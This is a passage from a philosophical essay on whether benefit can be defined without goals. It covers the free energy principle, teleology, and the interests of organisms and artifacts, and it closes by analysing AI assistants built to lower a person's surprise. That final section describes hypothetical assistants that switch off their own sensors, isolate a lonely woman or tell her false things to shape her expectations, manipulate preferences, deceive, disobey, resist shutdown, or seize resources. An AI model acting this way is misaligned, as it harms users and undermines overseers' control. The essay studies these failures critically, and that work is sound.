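Defenders of the free energy principle can reply that it does not have to assign fixed probabilities to states. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) restates the principle for *paths*, the routes a system takes through its states over time. This version does not assume that the system settles into a steady pattern. It also defines a blanket by its history rather than its present state. This helps with the bacterium, because the history of its surface includes the moment when the nutrient cloud passed.

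The surprise of a path measures how far the system's actual changes depart from the changes that its model predicts. In a simplified version with one variable and independent random disturbances,

surprise of a path = sum over all steps of (actual change − predicted change)²/(2σ²) + a constant

where σ is the usual size of the disturbances. Suppose a seedling should grow 10 centimetres a year and σ is 2 centimetres. A year without growth adds 10²/8 = 12.5 nats, while a year with 9 centimetres of growth adds only about 0.1. If watering makes the difference, its benefit is 12.4 nats. Standing still is now a failure, as it should be for a seedling. (Growing 20 centimetres would also add 12.5 nats, so the measure still penalizes doing unusually well.)

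Friston and colleagues do assume that the rules of change stay the same over the period they study, and they consider only periods short enough for this to be roughly true. A caterpillar's rules seem to change when it pupates, though one can argue that they stay fixed if the model also includes hormones and gene activity. This is plausible for metamorphosis, which repeats in every generation, but it does not resolve Nave's objection, because nobody can include variables for abilities that do not exist yet.

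The path version has a more serious problem as a measure of benefit. Friston and colleagues write that the most probable paths "can be interpreted as the preferred trajectories that characterise a system", but a freezing mammal's most probable path leads to death. Suppose the mammal is losing a degree an hour when a helper brings it into a warm shelter. If the predictions are based on freezing animals left outside, warming departs greatly from them and counts as harm. If the model includes the shelter, it predicts warming inside and cooling outside, so neither path is surprising and the rescue counts as no benefit.

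Using the typical life of a species as the standard avoids this result, but then protecting an acorn from squirrels would count as harming it. If one acorn in 10,000 becomes a mature oak, growing up has a surprise of ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, and dying young has almost none.

Doctors avoid this problem with growth charts, which compare a child with healthy children of the same age. Path surprise can work in the same way if the model comes from oaks that grew well, whatever happened to the other acorns. It can then detect that a seedling is falling behind, or that a freezing mammal is leaving the path of a healthy one. Choosing the healthy examples takes the same kind of evidence and judgement as choosing a set-point, and the examples have to cover every stage of life. The choice also determines the result for the salmon. Suppose 99% of healthy salmon that reach maturity die within a month of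 spawning. Dying within that month then has a surprise of 0.01 nats and surviving it has one of 4.6, so the measure would count a helper who kept a spawned salmon alive and well as harming it by 4.6 nats.

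## Checking for hidden goals and for things that cannot be benefited

A model built from healthy oaks contains a standard for how an oak should grow, and a sceptic could say that this standard is just a goal under another name. If so, the definition fails to define benefit without goals. It can also fail by including things that cannot be benefited. A rock can stay within limits by staying in one piece, but hardly anyone thinks that we can benefit a rock.

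### Shah's restatement

Flint's essay describes optimizing systems, which tend towards a small target set from a much larger range of starting points. The essay led Shah to reword the claim that helping something means viewing it as pursuing a goal. In the new version, helping X "only means something when you view X as an optimizing system". Shah thought this might have been Flint's point all along, and would not have been surprised if researchers could extend work on assistance games from agents to optimizing systems.

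A tree qualifies, and a helper can make it better at drawing up water and producing seeds without assuming that it wants anything. A ball in a valley, Flint's simplest example, also qualifies, because it reaches the bottom from almost any point on the slopes. If watering helps the tree by bringing it nearer to where it tends to go, then pushing the ball downhill helps the ball. Shah gave only a necessary condition for helping, so a defender could add another condition that the ball doesn't meet. Philosophers and engineers have been looking for such a condition since the 1940s.

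### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, sort behaviour by what an observer can see from outside the object. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, which excludes a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A roulette wheel is not purposeful. Neither is a clock, although its makers had a purpose, because its movement does not lead to any final state. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful, and it also uses negative feedback because it corrects its course using its distance from the target. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve "teleological" for behaviour of this kind, which includes a cat chasing a mouse.

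By this standard, the drive contains a goal for every variable. Feedback responds to the margin of error, which is the gap between the present state and the goal. Each term of the drive is the weighted square of such a gap. The survival and surprise measures don't require feedback, because a rock can stay intact, or in its usual state, without correcting anything.

However, feedback is a poor guide to what is good for a creature. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright. Freshwater plankton move up and down each day, and Wright believed that experiments with artificial light could show that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant. The plankton benefit from something that varies with the light, which Wright thought was a steady supply of oxygen and Okasha thinks is more likely to be safety from predators. If a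 helper kept the light constant in a tank full of fish, the goal of the feedback loop would be met, but the fish would still eat the plankton.

Feedback also can't explain why a salmon keeps heading for the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up, because the stream no longer sends a signal. Okasha concludes that a system's behaviour falls far short of determining its goal.

### Nagel's conditions and Bedau's pendulums

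The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed stricter tests. A goal-directed system must be *plastic*, able to reach its goal from different starting points and by different routes, and *persistent*, adjusting when something pushes it off course. For example, the kidneys and muscles keep the water content of a mammal's blood near 90%, whether the animal has just drunk or has been sweating. But Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that a marble in a bowl also passes both tests, because it rolls back to the bottom from any side, however often someone nudges it.

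To exclude the marble, Nagel also required that the system's variables be independent of each other. A steam engine's governor, for example, has spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and reduce the supply of steam. Until someone connects the governor to the engine, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed, so the balance between them comes from how the parts fit together and not from a law of nature alone. Bedau replies that the marble's balance also depends on structure, because nothing brings the marble back if someone smashes the bowl.

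Requiring a more complicated mechanism doesn't help either. Bedau imagines a steel pendulum hanging from a balloon by a rubber band, with an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall and traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge controlling the temperature of the rubber. The causes of the pendulum's motion are very indirect, but it has no more of a goal than a plain pendulum.

According to Bedau, the pendulum lacks a benefit. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a governor is good for the people who use the engine, but a marble can settle in a bowl without benefiting anything. To test this, Bedau imagines a creature whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The marble moves exactly as before, but now it has a function, because the creature stays upright as long as the marble stays at the bottom. A simple pendulum-like system inside an intricate solar system would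 still have no function, so being part of something complicated is not enough.

Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds a similar complaint in mid-twentieth-century philosophers such as Hans Jonas. They objected that the feedback theory left out the individual who has the goals and benefits when they are met. A torpedo gets its purpose from the people who make and use it, so it can't serve as the model for purposes in general.

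These arguments rely heavily on our readiness to see a goal in one case and not in another, which may depend more on our psychology than on the marbles. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* quotes Nagel recalling that physicists before Newton thought even falling bodies and rising smoke had goals. Nagel left open whether the line between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis. Okasha cites psychological studies suggesting that people see purposes where there are none, and thinks the processes philosophers call goal-directed may have little in common except the reaction they provoke. In Okasha's view, the best hope for a real common feature is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. A tree might have no goals by that test, and Shah's helper would then have no goal to work with.

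### A target that is not a goal

A goal-free definition needs a reason to prefer one target to another. Without one, the measure is arbitrary, and a helper could choose 30 °C for the mammal as easily as 37 °C. But if the reason is that the body tends to return to 37 °C, then the mammal has a target and moves towards it, which is all the feedback theory requires for a goal.

We can avoid relying on a hidden goal by taking the target from evidence about health, which can conflict with the system's own tendencies. For example, the body of the man described earlier defends a systolic blood pressure of 150. In the feedback sense, 150 is his body's goal, and a helper who served that goal would keep drugs from lowering it. If he is at high risk of heart disease, the SPRINT trial supports a target below 120, which can't be his body's goal because his body works against it.

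This version of the definition has no hidden goal, but it does assume something about value, because the lower target still rests on a judgement about which outcome is better for him. Bedau's argument suggests that a goal-based definition has to assume it too. If drawing up water counts as one of a tree's goals only because water is good for the tree, we can't explain why water is good for it by citing the goal. Bedau doubts that this kind of circularity is serious, because people can understand what a goal is and what a benefit is separately, even if a full theory would explain them together. That may be enough for a theory of goals, but it doesn't help a helper who doesn't yet know whether more water would be good for the tree.

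### Six test cases

We can check whether the measures include too much by applying them to a thermostat, a rock, a candle flame, a car, a virus and a tumour.

Under the survival formula, all six can be benefited, because the formula only requires naming the states in which each is intact. Suppose a hammer is about to shatter a rock. Moving the rock away lowers its chance of leaving the viable set from 1 to 0, which is a benefit of 1, the same as for food that saves a starving animal. Cleaning a thermostat's contacts, shielding a flame from a draught, changing a car's oil, keeping a virus particle out of the sun and giving a tumour a better blood supply also count as benefits.

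Defining benefit as a reduction in surprise has the same problem. If 999 in 1,000 rocks of this kind are whole, being whole has a surprise of 0.001 nats and being shattered has one of 6.9, so saving a rock from being shattered counts as a benefit of 6.9 nats. The free energy principle gives no reason to exclude the rock, since it is nearly a tautology and is supposed to apply to anything that persists. We could base the model on healthy examples and say that no rock is healthy, but then we would be using our idea of health, rather than the formula, to exclude the rock.

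The drive is more selective if a set-point requires the physiologists' full feedback loop, with a sensor and an error detector. A rock has neither. A flame may return to its old height after a draught, and a lake may refill after a dry spell, but nothing measures the flame's height or the lake's depth. A virus particle outside a cell has no metabolism to regulate. Tumour cells do qualify, because they regulate their salt and acidity much as other cells do.

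Unfortunately, a heating system with a thermostat also qualifies. If someone has set it to 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C, its drive is 9, so warming the room to 20 °C benefits the system by 9. The strangest result is that holding the car at its chosen speed benefits it, while an oil change benefits it only by helping to keep its speed and engine temperature on target. This is because the car's cruise control and cooling system have set-points, but no feedback loop tops up its oil.

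Bedau offers a simpler case, the vortex that forms in a draining bath. It needs a continual supply of water to last, but the water is not good for it. On Bedau's view, something can be good for a vortex or a plant only if the recipient has interests of its own, independent of what anyone else values, and the thing promotes those interests. The three formulas cover only the second condition, by measuring how much something helps. Determining which things have interests at all requires another account.

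### Whether artifacts qualify if organisms do

Many environmental philosophers think that every living thing has interests, even if it feels nothing. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, explains that they usually argue for this from functions. A tree's roots have the function of taking in water, so watering is good for the tree. But a knife's edge has the function of cutting, and few people think sharpening a knife is good for the knife.

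Paul Taylor answers that a machine's goals are derivative, because they come from its makers' purposes, whereas a living thing's goals are its own. Gary Varner instead appeals to natural selection, which shaped the tree but not the knife. John Basl and Ronald Sandler reject both answers by pointing to organisms that people have bred or engineered for a purpose. Farmers bred sheep for wool, but breaking a sheep's legs is bad for the sheep even if its wool is unaffected. Goals that come from other people are also no less a person's own, as when parents steer a child towards music.

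Varner's test also seems to use the wrong criterion. Under it, a bacterium that engineers had designed from scratch would have no interests, even if it fed and repaired itself like any other bacterium. The test might also imply that certain clay crystals have interests, since they copy themselves and, according to an argument by Bedau that Moosavi reports, can meet the conditions for natural selection.

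Basl and Sandler conclude that artifacts have a good of their own if trees do. In *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, Basl calls the opposite belief, that trees have a good of their own and artifacts do not, a "central dogma" of environmental ethics. He defines an organism's ends as the effects for which selection favoured its ancestors, and counts whatever promotes those ends as good for it. Designers also select parts for their effects, so a car's wheels have ends too. On this view, oil is literally good for the car, and would still be good for it even if humans died out.

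Basl adds that nobody has to care about the interests of artifacts. In one of his thought experiments, the last woman on Earth destroys her remaining artifacts and does nothing wrong. Moosavi answers that the example is equally consistent with artifacts having no interests. *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that Basl's argument creates a dilemma for people who think that all living things matter morally. They can reject the appeal to selection and lose what Basl considers the only basis for a tree's welfare, or accept it and have to grant moral status to many things that, in Basl's view, nobody wants to give it to.

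Moosavi's own solution explains function in terms of benefit. We say a heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, because pumping is good for the animal. Similarly, a car can carry people, make noise and pollute the air, but only carrying people is its function, because that is what people want from it. Without people, there would be no basis for saying a car has a function, but a tree's roots would still have theirs, so the beneficiary must be the tree. This also explains why a heart can have a function without having interests of its own.

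Moosavi acknowledges that the argument can't independently establish which things have interests. It shows only what people are committed to if they already ascribe functions in this sense, and someone who doubts that trees have interests can refuse to ascribe such functions to them. The same problem arises with viruses. The Nature Institute quotes the biologist Robert Trivers as remarking that even a virus "appears organized to do something". If a virus's coat has the function of protecting its genes, and nothing outside the virus benefits, then the virus itself seems to benefit. But someone who doubts that anything can be good for a virus will say that the coat protects the genes without having that function.

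### Parts that maintain one another

Another approach looks at how a system works now. In *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, Christensen and Bickhard object that the selection account mainly explains how an organism's parts got there and treats the organization of the whole as a side issue. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) define functions as causal relations subject to *closure* in living systems. Closure means that the system's activity maintains the conditions it depends on, as when the heart pumps blood to the tissues that keep it working. Supporters of this account also require *differentiation*, meaning that distinct parts help maintain the whole in different ways.

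This approach treats engineered and natural bacteria the same way. It would even apply to a flower assembled by chance a minute ago, whereas on the selection account such a flower has no good of its own until it has a history.

The account also handles most test cases well. It excludes a rock, which has no parts that rebuild one another. A car's oil pump protects the engine, but the engine doesn't replace a worn pump, and a thermostat can't repair its own switch. A virus particle maintains nothing until it enters a cell, and then it depends on the cell's machinery. The cells of a tumour do maintain themselves, so the account includes them.

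The flame is harder to classify. Its heat melts the wax that feeds it, so it helps to maintain itself, and the account can exclude it only by saying that it has no distinct parts. But in a sufficiently detailed description, it seems to have parts that make different contributions. The pool of melted wax supplies fuel, the wick carries it upwards, and the rising hot air draws in oxygen.

Reproduction also causes trouble for this account. If a part has a function only when it helps to maintain the organism that maintains it, a bamboo's flowers have no function, because the plant dies after flowering. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) extends the account across generations to cover such cases. But the beneficiary may then be a line of bamboos, and a helper still needs to know what is good for the individual plant.

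Justin Garson's example of panic disorder, which Moosavi describes, raises a different objection. After an attack, people watch their bodies more closely for warning signs, which makes another attack more likely. They also avoid the places where attacks have happened, so they have fewer chances to discover that their fears are false. Several distinct mechanisms therefore help keep the disorder going. But a therapist who cures it helps the patient without harming the disorder.

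### Persisting and faring well

The more general objection behind these counterexamples is that lasting longer is not the same as faring better. Bedau imagines a stick that floats down a river, catches against a rock and is held there by the backwash the stick creates. The backwash explains why the stick stays there, but staying does it no good. Moosavi makes the same point about the heart. Its pumping may explain why it is still there, but we can't infer that this is good unless we already assume it is good for the animal to continue.

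One reply is that a living thing, unlike a rock, has something at stake because it has to keep working in order to exist. This difference is real, but a flame also goes out when it stops working, so by the same reasoning flames would have interests too.

Bedau has a better reply, that we don't need to derive a plant's good from its persistence. We can investigate whether acid makes a plant less healthy, and this is much less controversial than claims about justice or moral duty. Health is then an additional standard, which an organism can fail to meet even if it lasts a long time. The organizational account could still be useful for identifying which things can be healthy or unhealthy, and we could use trials and comparisons to work out the details. The account would then also not imply that the pen is better for an animal just because the animal lives longer there.

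### The sentience requirement

Peter Singer and others think this search is a mistake, because only *sentient* beings, which can suffer and feel enjoyment, have interests. When we say that watering is good for a tree, we may be speaking metaphorically or projecting our own interests onto it. This view excludes all six test cases without appealing to closure or selection. It doesn't reintroduce goals either, because being in pain is not the same as having an aim. But it also excludes Wentworth's bacteria and the tree that Flint thought was easy to help.

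People who argue that a tree can have interests distinguish between having an interest in something and taking an interest in it. Bruckner illustrates this with gut microbes, which a person can have an interest in without taking any interest in them. A sentientist can accept the distinction and say that the microbes matter because they affect how the person will feel, or how long their conscious life will last. The example therefore shows that a being with feelings can have interests it never notices, but not that a being without feelings can have interests.

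A stronger reply is that claims about what is good for trees are unlike metaphors or projections, because people can be wrong about them. A gardener can be wrong about how much water a tree needs, and may find out only when its roots rot. But a driver can be equally wrong about which oil a car needs. The sentientist will say that both mistakes are about what keeps a thing working, and that neither the tree nor the car is better off for being kept working. Those who think trees can be benefited still need to explain how a tree differs from a car, and closure seems the most promising explanation.

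### Which cases each account gets right

The table shows whether we could benefit each thing according to the measures and the main accounts.

| Account | Tree | Rock | Flame | Thermostat | Car | Virus | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival or surprise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drive | Yes | No | No | Yes | In part | No | Its cells |
| Natural selection (Varner) | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | Perhaps its cells |
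| Any selection (Basl and Sandler) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps its cells |
| Functions presuppose a beneficiary (Moosavi) | Yes | No | No | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Organizational | Yes | No | Disputed | No | No | No | Its cells |
| Sentience | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

(Selection may apply to a tumour's cells because they vary and compete with one another inside the body.)

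If we can benefit a tree but not a rock, a flame, a thermostat or a car, then survival and surprise get only the tree right. The drive also gets the rock and the flame right, as does Basl and Sandler's account. The sentience requirement gets only the tree wrong. Varner's account gets all five right but is wrong about the engineered bacterium and possibly the clay crystals. Moosavi's account also gets all five right, but only if we already accept that a tree's parts have functions in the required sense.

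The organizational account classifies four of the cases correctly, but it is disputed whether the account implies that a flame can be benefited. A helper using it would still have to decide not to count flames. It is nonetheless the most useful of these accounts to a helper, because they can check whether a thing's parts maintain one another without knowing its history or what it feels.

The virus and the tumour are less useful for choosing between the accounts, because people disagree about them. It is not absurd to say that a richer blood supply is good for a tumour's cells, since it can be good for them without anyone having a reason to provide it.

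## Giving an AI assistant the aim of lowering someone's surprise

Nobody doubts that people can benefit, so an assistant with a human user avoids the trouble with thermostats and flames. But a machine that aims to improve a surprise score will look for any action that does so, whereas a vet who uses the score can ignore it when it gives a silly answer. Da Costa and colleagues define a person's well-being as the log evidence for the person's model of the world, and sketch an assistant that aims to keep this quantity high. They present the sketch as a way of thinking about AI alignment and do not recommend building it as it stands.

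### From a person's model to the assistant's choice

The assistant first has to learn how the person expects the world to go. It observes what the person sees and does, assumes that the person acts to keep expected free energy low (or pursues some other stated objective), and infers a model that would produce this behaviour. This is much easier if the person's model is like the assistant's own, because the assistant can then imagine itself in the person's place. But a teacher and a pupil organize a subject differently, so a teaching assistant would have to learn which concepts the pupil has before it could estimate any probabilities. Da Costa and colleagues note that psychiatry researchers already do something similar on a small scale when they compare several models of a patient's choices and keep the one that explains them best. Different beliefs and preferences can also lead to the same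 behaviour, as with the three animals that left the same dark room.

Next, the assistant estimates what the person is experiencing. The person's harm is the surprise of that experience under the inferred model.

Finally, the assistant chooses a plan by expected free energy. Agents of this kind usually have preferences about many things, but Da Costa and colleagues remove every outside variable except the person's harm:

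score of a plan = KL[predicted harm, preferred harm] + average uncertainty about what the assistant will observe, given the harm

A lower score is better. The first term is risk and the second is ambiguity. The designers choose the preferred distribution so that low harm is more probable than high harm. One suggestion is an exponential curve; in its simplest form, the probability falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each extra nat of harm. The assistant still has to model food, weather and other people, but only to predict harm.

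Da Costa and colleagues expect the ambiguity term to make the assistant cautious and curious, so that it asks what someone means before acting on a request. The term can also favor a worse situation because it is easier to observe. Expected free energy ranked the meadow above the thicket, although the meadow had more predators, because the mammal could see them there. In the same way, the assistant may prefer a flat where a woman has more bad days if cameras there show it exactly how she is.

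Disconnecting its own sensors would also improve the assistant's score. If a sensor always gives the same blank reading, the assistant has no uncertainty about what it will observe, so the ambiguity falls to zero regardless of how she is doing. An assistant that minimized the average harm it predicted would avoid both results.

### Asimov's laws

Da Costa and colleagues use this score to express the First Law of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), which forbids a robot from injuring a human or, through inaction, allowing one to come to harm. "Harm" here covers anything improbable under the person's model, so the law requires more than preventing injuries.

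To protect several people, the assistant predicts the harm to each. One option is to give everyone the same preferred distribution and multiply the probabilities. With the exponential curve, the product depends only on the total harm, so 10 nats of harm to one person counts the same as 1 nat to each of ten people. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that how to combine harms across people is an ethical and social question, and they leave it open.

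Under Asimov's Second Law, robots must obey orders unless this conflicts with the First Law, and under the Third they must protect themselves unless this conflicts with either of the others. Da Costa and colleagues put the other outside variables back into the score with no initial preference among their values, and let the assistant learn which values help to keep harm low, rather than programming in either law. A person who gives an order usually expects someone to carry it out, so disobedience would surprise them and the assistant learns to obey. It might also learn to protect itself, because it can't prevent harm if it no longer exists.

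Neither lesson is reliable. If the assistant refuses often enough, the person will stop expecting it to obey, and its refusals will no longer be surprising. The assistant's reason to protect itself could also be a reason to resist being switched off whenever it predicts that the person would be worse off without it.

Da Costa and colleagues state several limits themselves:

- A rock at rest behaves just as a person expects, so it counts as aligned with that person, but it isn't helpful. (The comparison with what would have happened otherwise handles this case, since the rock makes no difference.)
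- The assistant would do what makes people better off by its own estimate, even if they don't know about it or have ordered it not to. Da Costa and colleagues suggest limiting what it can do until it understands well enough what is good for them.
- It may deceive people if deception improves their well-being, as with white lies. Understanding others can also help a competitor to manipulate them.
- It plans only as far ahead as it thinks the person does, so it may not protect someone from a danger they can't foresee. With several people, it should plan as far ahead as the most far-sighted of them.
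- It requires agents that can learn and represent other agents whose models differ from their own, "a capability that remains to be developed".

### The free-energy equilibrium

Gut bacteria generally get on well with their host, presumably without modelling what the host is thinking. Da Costa and colleagues therefore consider a second route to alignment, in which no agent has to infer another's model. They ask which kinds of interaction maximize well-being for each member of a group, a condition they call a *free-energy equilibrium*. Engineers might then design agents that move their surroundings towards it.

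The term "free-energy equilibrium" comes from *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), which extends ideas from game theory to agents with limited rationality and mistaken beliefs. Each agent tries to reduce the gap between what it believes will happen and what it prefers. The concept generalizes the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

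An equilibrium is a weak guarantee, because every agent may still prefer another outcome. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium for selfish players, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes an approximate equilibrium of the same kind, in which no agent can lower its own expected free energy unless the others change their behaviour. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2024) studied games between active inference agents and found that the group's expected free energy was not necessarily at its lowest.

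Low surprise for everyone would not be enough either. A lonely man who expects no visitors and friends who don't expect to visit him can all have very low surprise.

### The woman who expects visitors

Suppose the woman's model gives a probability of 0.8 to a visitor coming on any given day, but visitors come on only 0.2 of days. Her average surprise is

−0.2 ln 0.8 − 0.8 ln 0.2 = 1.33 nats a day

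An assistant could lower her surprise by arranging more visits or by changing what she expects. The table compares four options. The fourth column uses the expectations she ends up with, and the last column uses the ones she started with.

| What the assistant does | Days with a visit | Her expectation | Surprise, current model | Surprise, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
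| Brings more visitors | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Persuades her to expect fewer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Ends the visits and waits | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 |

Under her current model, persuading her to expect less scores the same as bringing the visitors she expects. Ending the visits scores better than either, because days without visitors are easy to predict. A visitor every day would also score 0.01 once she expected one with a probability of 0.99, so the score can't distinguish constant company from none. The assistant would probably find it easier to turn people away than to find a visitor every day.

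Ending her visits lowers her total surprise only over a long enough period. Suppose her expectation of a visit has the weight of 20 days' experience, 16 with a visit and 4 without, and each further day without a visit adds one to the 4. Over the first 30 days, ending the visits produces a total surprise of about 22 nats, compared with 15 if she has visits on 80% of days. Over 90 days, it produces about 36, compared with 45. The assistant will therefore find visitors for her if it plans one month ahead, but isolate her if it plans three months ahead. Isolation becomes the better plan after about two months, even though her expectation of a visit would take more than four years to fall to 0.01.

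The starving captive's expectations adapted while its captor waited, but the woman's assistant has a reason to change her expectations. It could speed up the change by telling her that her friends are busy or have moved away.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, describes the corresponding risk for a machine that lowers its own surprise. A powerful predictor could take control of resources to ensure that it received only inputs that are easy to predict, which Kiefer calls "active inference" in a footnote. Kiefer discusses this alongside a robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and therefore switches off its camera. The First Law assistant would control someone else's inputs in the same way.

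### Whose model keeps the score

The obvious remedy is to keep scoring by the woman's original model. The last column of the table shows that persuading her to expect less then doesn't improve the score, and ending the visits worsens it. But the assistant's best plan is to bring a visitor every day, which scores 0.22, even though she expects to be alone about one day in five.

But the original model also counts welcome changes of mind as harm. Suppose she takes up painting, asks for more time alone and is happy with a visitor on 20% of days. Her average surprise is then 0.50 by her current model but 1.33 by the original, so an assistant using the original would keep sending visitors. The result is even worse with migraines. If a woman originally expects a migraine on 80% of days, her original model gives a surprise of 1.61 for every day without one. A permanent cure would therefore count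 as the worst outcome in the table, whereas her current model would rightly make it the best.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies the same choice for assistants that maximize preference satisfaction. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates this at first, so the system loses 100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system then gains 100 points each time it shows him more. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment and plans at least three steps ahead, its best policy is always to convert him.

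Scoring by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and will convert him back if he changes his mind. Scoring this way can also push people into lives they will dislike. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he would dislike being one. An assistant that scored by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

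One of the eight ways of scoring they compare uses the preferences people would have developed if the AI system had done nothing. If visitors had kept coming on only 20% of days without the assistant, the woman would eventually have come to expect them about that often. Bringing visitors on 80% of days would then score 1.33, and leaving things alone would score 0.50. The assistant aims for the lower score, so it would take her loneliness as the standard and count the extra visits as a harm to her.

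Another option is to act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as without the AI system. Adding visits fails this test because it lowers her surprise from 1.33 to 0.50 under the original model but raises it from 0.50 to 1.33 under the resigned one. Ending the visits also fails, because the original model counts that as a harm. Carroll and colleagues find that under this rule the only acceptable policy may be to do nothing. They conclude that all eight options they compare either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful. Changing how far ahead the system plans does not reliably help, because some kinds of influence help the system meet its objective immediately and others only later.

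They also show that the same mathematics can describe manipulation in one story and welcome influence in another. The visits and the migraines are an example. Their probabilities are identical, and we can tell which change is good for her only because we know what the probabilities refer to. A measure that uses only probabilities leaves that information out. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count. But people helping a friend, unlike an assistant given this aim, are not usually maximizing a score.

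### Experiments with empathic agents

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, tested simulated agents that take each other's outcomes into account. Pairs of agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds, with the payoffs given above. Each agent predicted what its partner would do and then chose the action with the lowest value of

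(1 − λ) × (own expected free energy) + λ × (partner's expected free energy)

where λ, the *empathy weight*, runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for one that considers only its partner. Some agents also learned about their partner's character as they played.

The payoffs explain most of the pattern in cooperation. If the partner cooperates, cooperating gives both players 3 points, so it is worth 3 for any λ. Defecting is worth 5(1 − λ), so cooperation is better when λ is above 0.4. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation is better when λ is above 0.2. When both agents had the same weight and learned about each other, both cooperated in about 20% of rounds at λ = 0.3, 53% at 0.4, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7. Cooperation rises gradually because the agents choose with some randomness.

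In another comparison, Albarracin and colleagues separated understanding a partner from caring about one. Pairs that learned about each other almost never cooperated when their empathy weight was zero, but with the same learning ability and a weight of 0.6, both partners cooperated in 95% of rounds. This supports Da Costa and colleagues' warning that a good model of other people does not make an agent benevolent.

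The caring agents were also easy to exploit. Against a partner that always defected, an agent with a weight of 0.6 scored nothing while its partner scored 5 points a round. The agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but cooperated anyway, because under its formula cooperating, which gave the partner 5 points, was worth 3 and defecting was worth 1. The weight was fixed, so the agent could not become less generous. Planning further ahead helped when the partner repaid cooperation. Against *tit-for-tat*, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, agents with a weight of 0.3 cooperated 47% of the time when they looked one step ahead and 95% when they looked two steps ahead.

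These experiments test cooperation, not whether lowering someone's surprise benefits them, because the partner's "expected free energy" is minus its expected points in the game. An agent doesn't infer what its partner expects from life and can't improve the partner's score by changing those expectations, so the trick of ending the visits could not have appeared. Albarracin and colleagues mention a 2024 system by Matsumura and others that comes closer. Its simulated robots estimate one another's internal states and can choose movements that lower another robot's expected free energy. The system was designed to help robots move around one another safely.

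### Systems with human users

*Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) describes how an active inference program could sit between a person and a computer, infer what the person wants and act on it. The paper is theoretical and has no working system. The same three researchers and two colleagues later built a simulated one in *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (Paterson, Stein and colleagues, 2026). They simulated an arm with three to six links and a user who wanted it to touch two of four objects at once. The program showed the user a possible movement, received a yes or no, updated its probabilities for each object and then moved the arm.

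The program often completed the task, though less often than when the researchers told it the targets. It sometimes succeeded without working out exactly which objects the user wanted. But the user was simulated too, and answered according to the same model that the program used to interpret the answers. Real people's answers would fit that model less well. The program also aimed to complete the user's task, which is an ordinary goal.

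*Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026) describes a program that used active inference to select trivia questions for 200 people online. It chose each question for how much the answer would reveal about what the person knew, and needed an average of 9.9 questions per person instead of the full set of 15. In a second experiment, it looked for the questions that best distinguished people by their level of education. The program reduced the researchers' uncertainty but did nothing about the participants' own surprise.

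To test the First Law proposal directly, researchers would need an assistant that infers what people expect and acts to make their lives less surprising. They would then need to measure independently whether those people were better off. They would also need to record whether people's expectations had changed, since a surprise score could fall because the assistant had helped them or because they had given up.

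### Whether the aim is free of goals

Da Costa and colleagues write that in active inference "expectations are preferences", and they describe alignment as complying with another's preferences. A goal-free definition of benefit must not start by ascribing preferences, so whether their account qualifies depends on what the inferred model contains.

If the model contains forecasts, the definition needs no goals but gives absurd results. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 90% chance that a biopsy will show cancer. An all-clear then has a surprise of 2.3 nats and a cancer diagnosis 0.1, so the good news counts as the greater harm. If the model instead contains what the patient wants, it might give the all-clear a probability of 0.99. The all-clear then has a surprise of 0.01 nats and cancer 4.6, as we would hope, but only because someone has written the patient's wishes into the model as probabilities.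 Murray-Smith and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's goals enter through a "preference prior", and that "surprise" in this field means something both unexpected and undesirable.

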